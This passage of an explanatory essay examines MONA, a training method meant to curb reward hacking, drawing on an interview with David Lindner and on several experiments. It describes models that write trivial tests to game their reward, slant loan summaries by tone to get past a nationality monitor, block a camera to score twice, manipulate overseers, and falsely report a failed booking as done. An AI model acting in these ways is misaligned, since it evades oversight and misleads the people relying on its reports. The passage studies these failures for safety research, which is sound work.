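In the delivery robot example, pressing and delivering are separate steps. Ordinary training on the report-defined rewards teaches the robot to press, because the home delivery that follows always scores 10. Under MONA, the only reward for pressing is the one the overseer gives at that step. An overseer who understands pressure might rate asking at 8.4 and pressing at 6. One who merely finds it odd to trap people in corridors will also mark pressing down, without knowing why it would have led to a higher reward. But an overseer who correctly predicts that the person will say "home" and that the delivery will score 10,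 yet overlooks how the robot obtained that answer, will approve of pressing. In this design, the overseer supplies the likelihood model instead of the robot.

The podcast host Daniel Filan pressed this point in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper (Filan 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). They agreed that an overseer is safe if they cannot foresee the high reward at all, or if they foresee it and also see what is wrong with it. The problem arises when the overseer foresees the high reward but not what is wrong with it. In Filan's example, an AI making chemicals happens on one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and well disposed. The overseer predicts that they will like the result, approves now for that reason, and so trains the AI to make the next batch a little stronger. Lindner's only answer to this example was that he thought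 such cases unlikely. He also accepted an older argument by Richard Ngo that a policy which manipulates people over many steps could score best even under MONA. But he claimed that training is much less likely to find such a policy, because its early steps would usually look strange to the overseer and receive less reward.

That claim is about what training does, so the experiments are relevant to it. In all three, the overseer was a program.

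In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed them. This is close to the report-defined robot, since the agent helps to write the standard it is judged by. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate, high-quality set, across ten runs of each method. Lindner told Filan that the rating model probably also slightly favored thorough tests, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA model avoided trivial ones. The team did not try a rater that scored tests on correctness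 alone.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then made a decision using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone when the applicant was English, and then to use the tone in its decision. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

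This protection is easily lost. In one variation, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary. Nationality began to influence the summaries again, because a summary with the right slant now earned approval directly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how far they depend on real outcomes. Having an overseer predict how useful a step will be is among the safest. Letting the overseer finish the task and basing approval on the result is riskier, because the agent then gains by steering the overseer into completing its scheme. If approval reproduces the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

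The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent earns 1 for every box, so it pays to block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original team's released data:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
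|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also stopped agents from using the camera trick when they had already learned it before training began, so it does more than steer exploration away from bad strategies. But the ideal approval came from a policy the researchers had already trained to behave well. When they added random noise to the approval, agents that looked only one step ahead often failed the task. Looking further ahead helped, until agents looked far enough to discover the camera trick. Even heavy noise left a range of safe look-ahead distances, though a narrower one.

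Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and unintended behaviour. The best resulting agent never used the camera trick, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate does suggest that good approval is hard to produce when nobody can compute it from the right answer. Lindner said the team had hoped for very realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them.

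Even when MONA works, the agent cannot learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time. The agent can still become better than its teacher. If approval reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, assuming perfect optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer check, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

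MONA does nothing to prevent manipulation that fits into a single step. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on user approval, and the chatbots falsely claimed, in a single message, that a failed booking had gone through. An agent trained with MONA on the same ratings would have the same incentive to send that message.

### The path that feedback leaves open

People cannot give useful feedback to a machine without seeing or hearing something of what it does, and whatever they see can change their beliefs. Removing that influence entirely would also remove the feedback. This objection applies to every design here, because each needs people's judgement at some point. But an agent that can influence people's beliefs has an incentive to do so only if its objective depends on the effects of that influence.

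A current-reward agent that plans around changes to its goal has an incentive to manipulate its user's beliefs, because it gains from any belief that keeps the user from correcting it. A delivery robot, for example, could assure the user that everything was going to plan, which is easier than taking a detour. An agent that ignores changes to its goal may influence its user just as much by accident, but it gains nothing by doing so.

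Counterfactual learning also removes the motive to manipulate reports, since the goal refers to what people would have said under the safe policy. But the agent must then work out what that would have been. After a year with the agent, a user's opinions are partly the result of its behavior, so it needs a model of how its behavior changes people's minds. That is much of what the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The data for such a model are hard to get, because collecting them would mean exposing people to the influence in question.

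The risk of manipulation is greatest for approval-directed agents and MONA, because their reward is the overseer's opinion. Short steps limit how much an agent can influence that opinion before the overseer judges it, but they don't help if the step itself contains the persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but they acknowledge that this makes single-step manipulation more likely. An overseer who refuses the explanation avoids that added risk, but may have to judge a step they don't understand.
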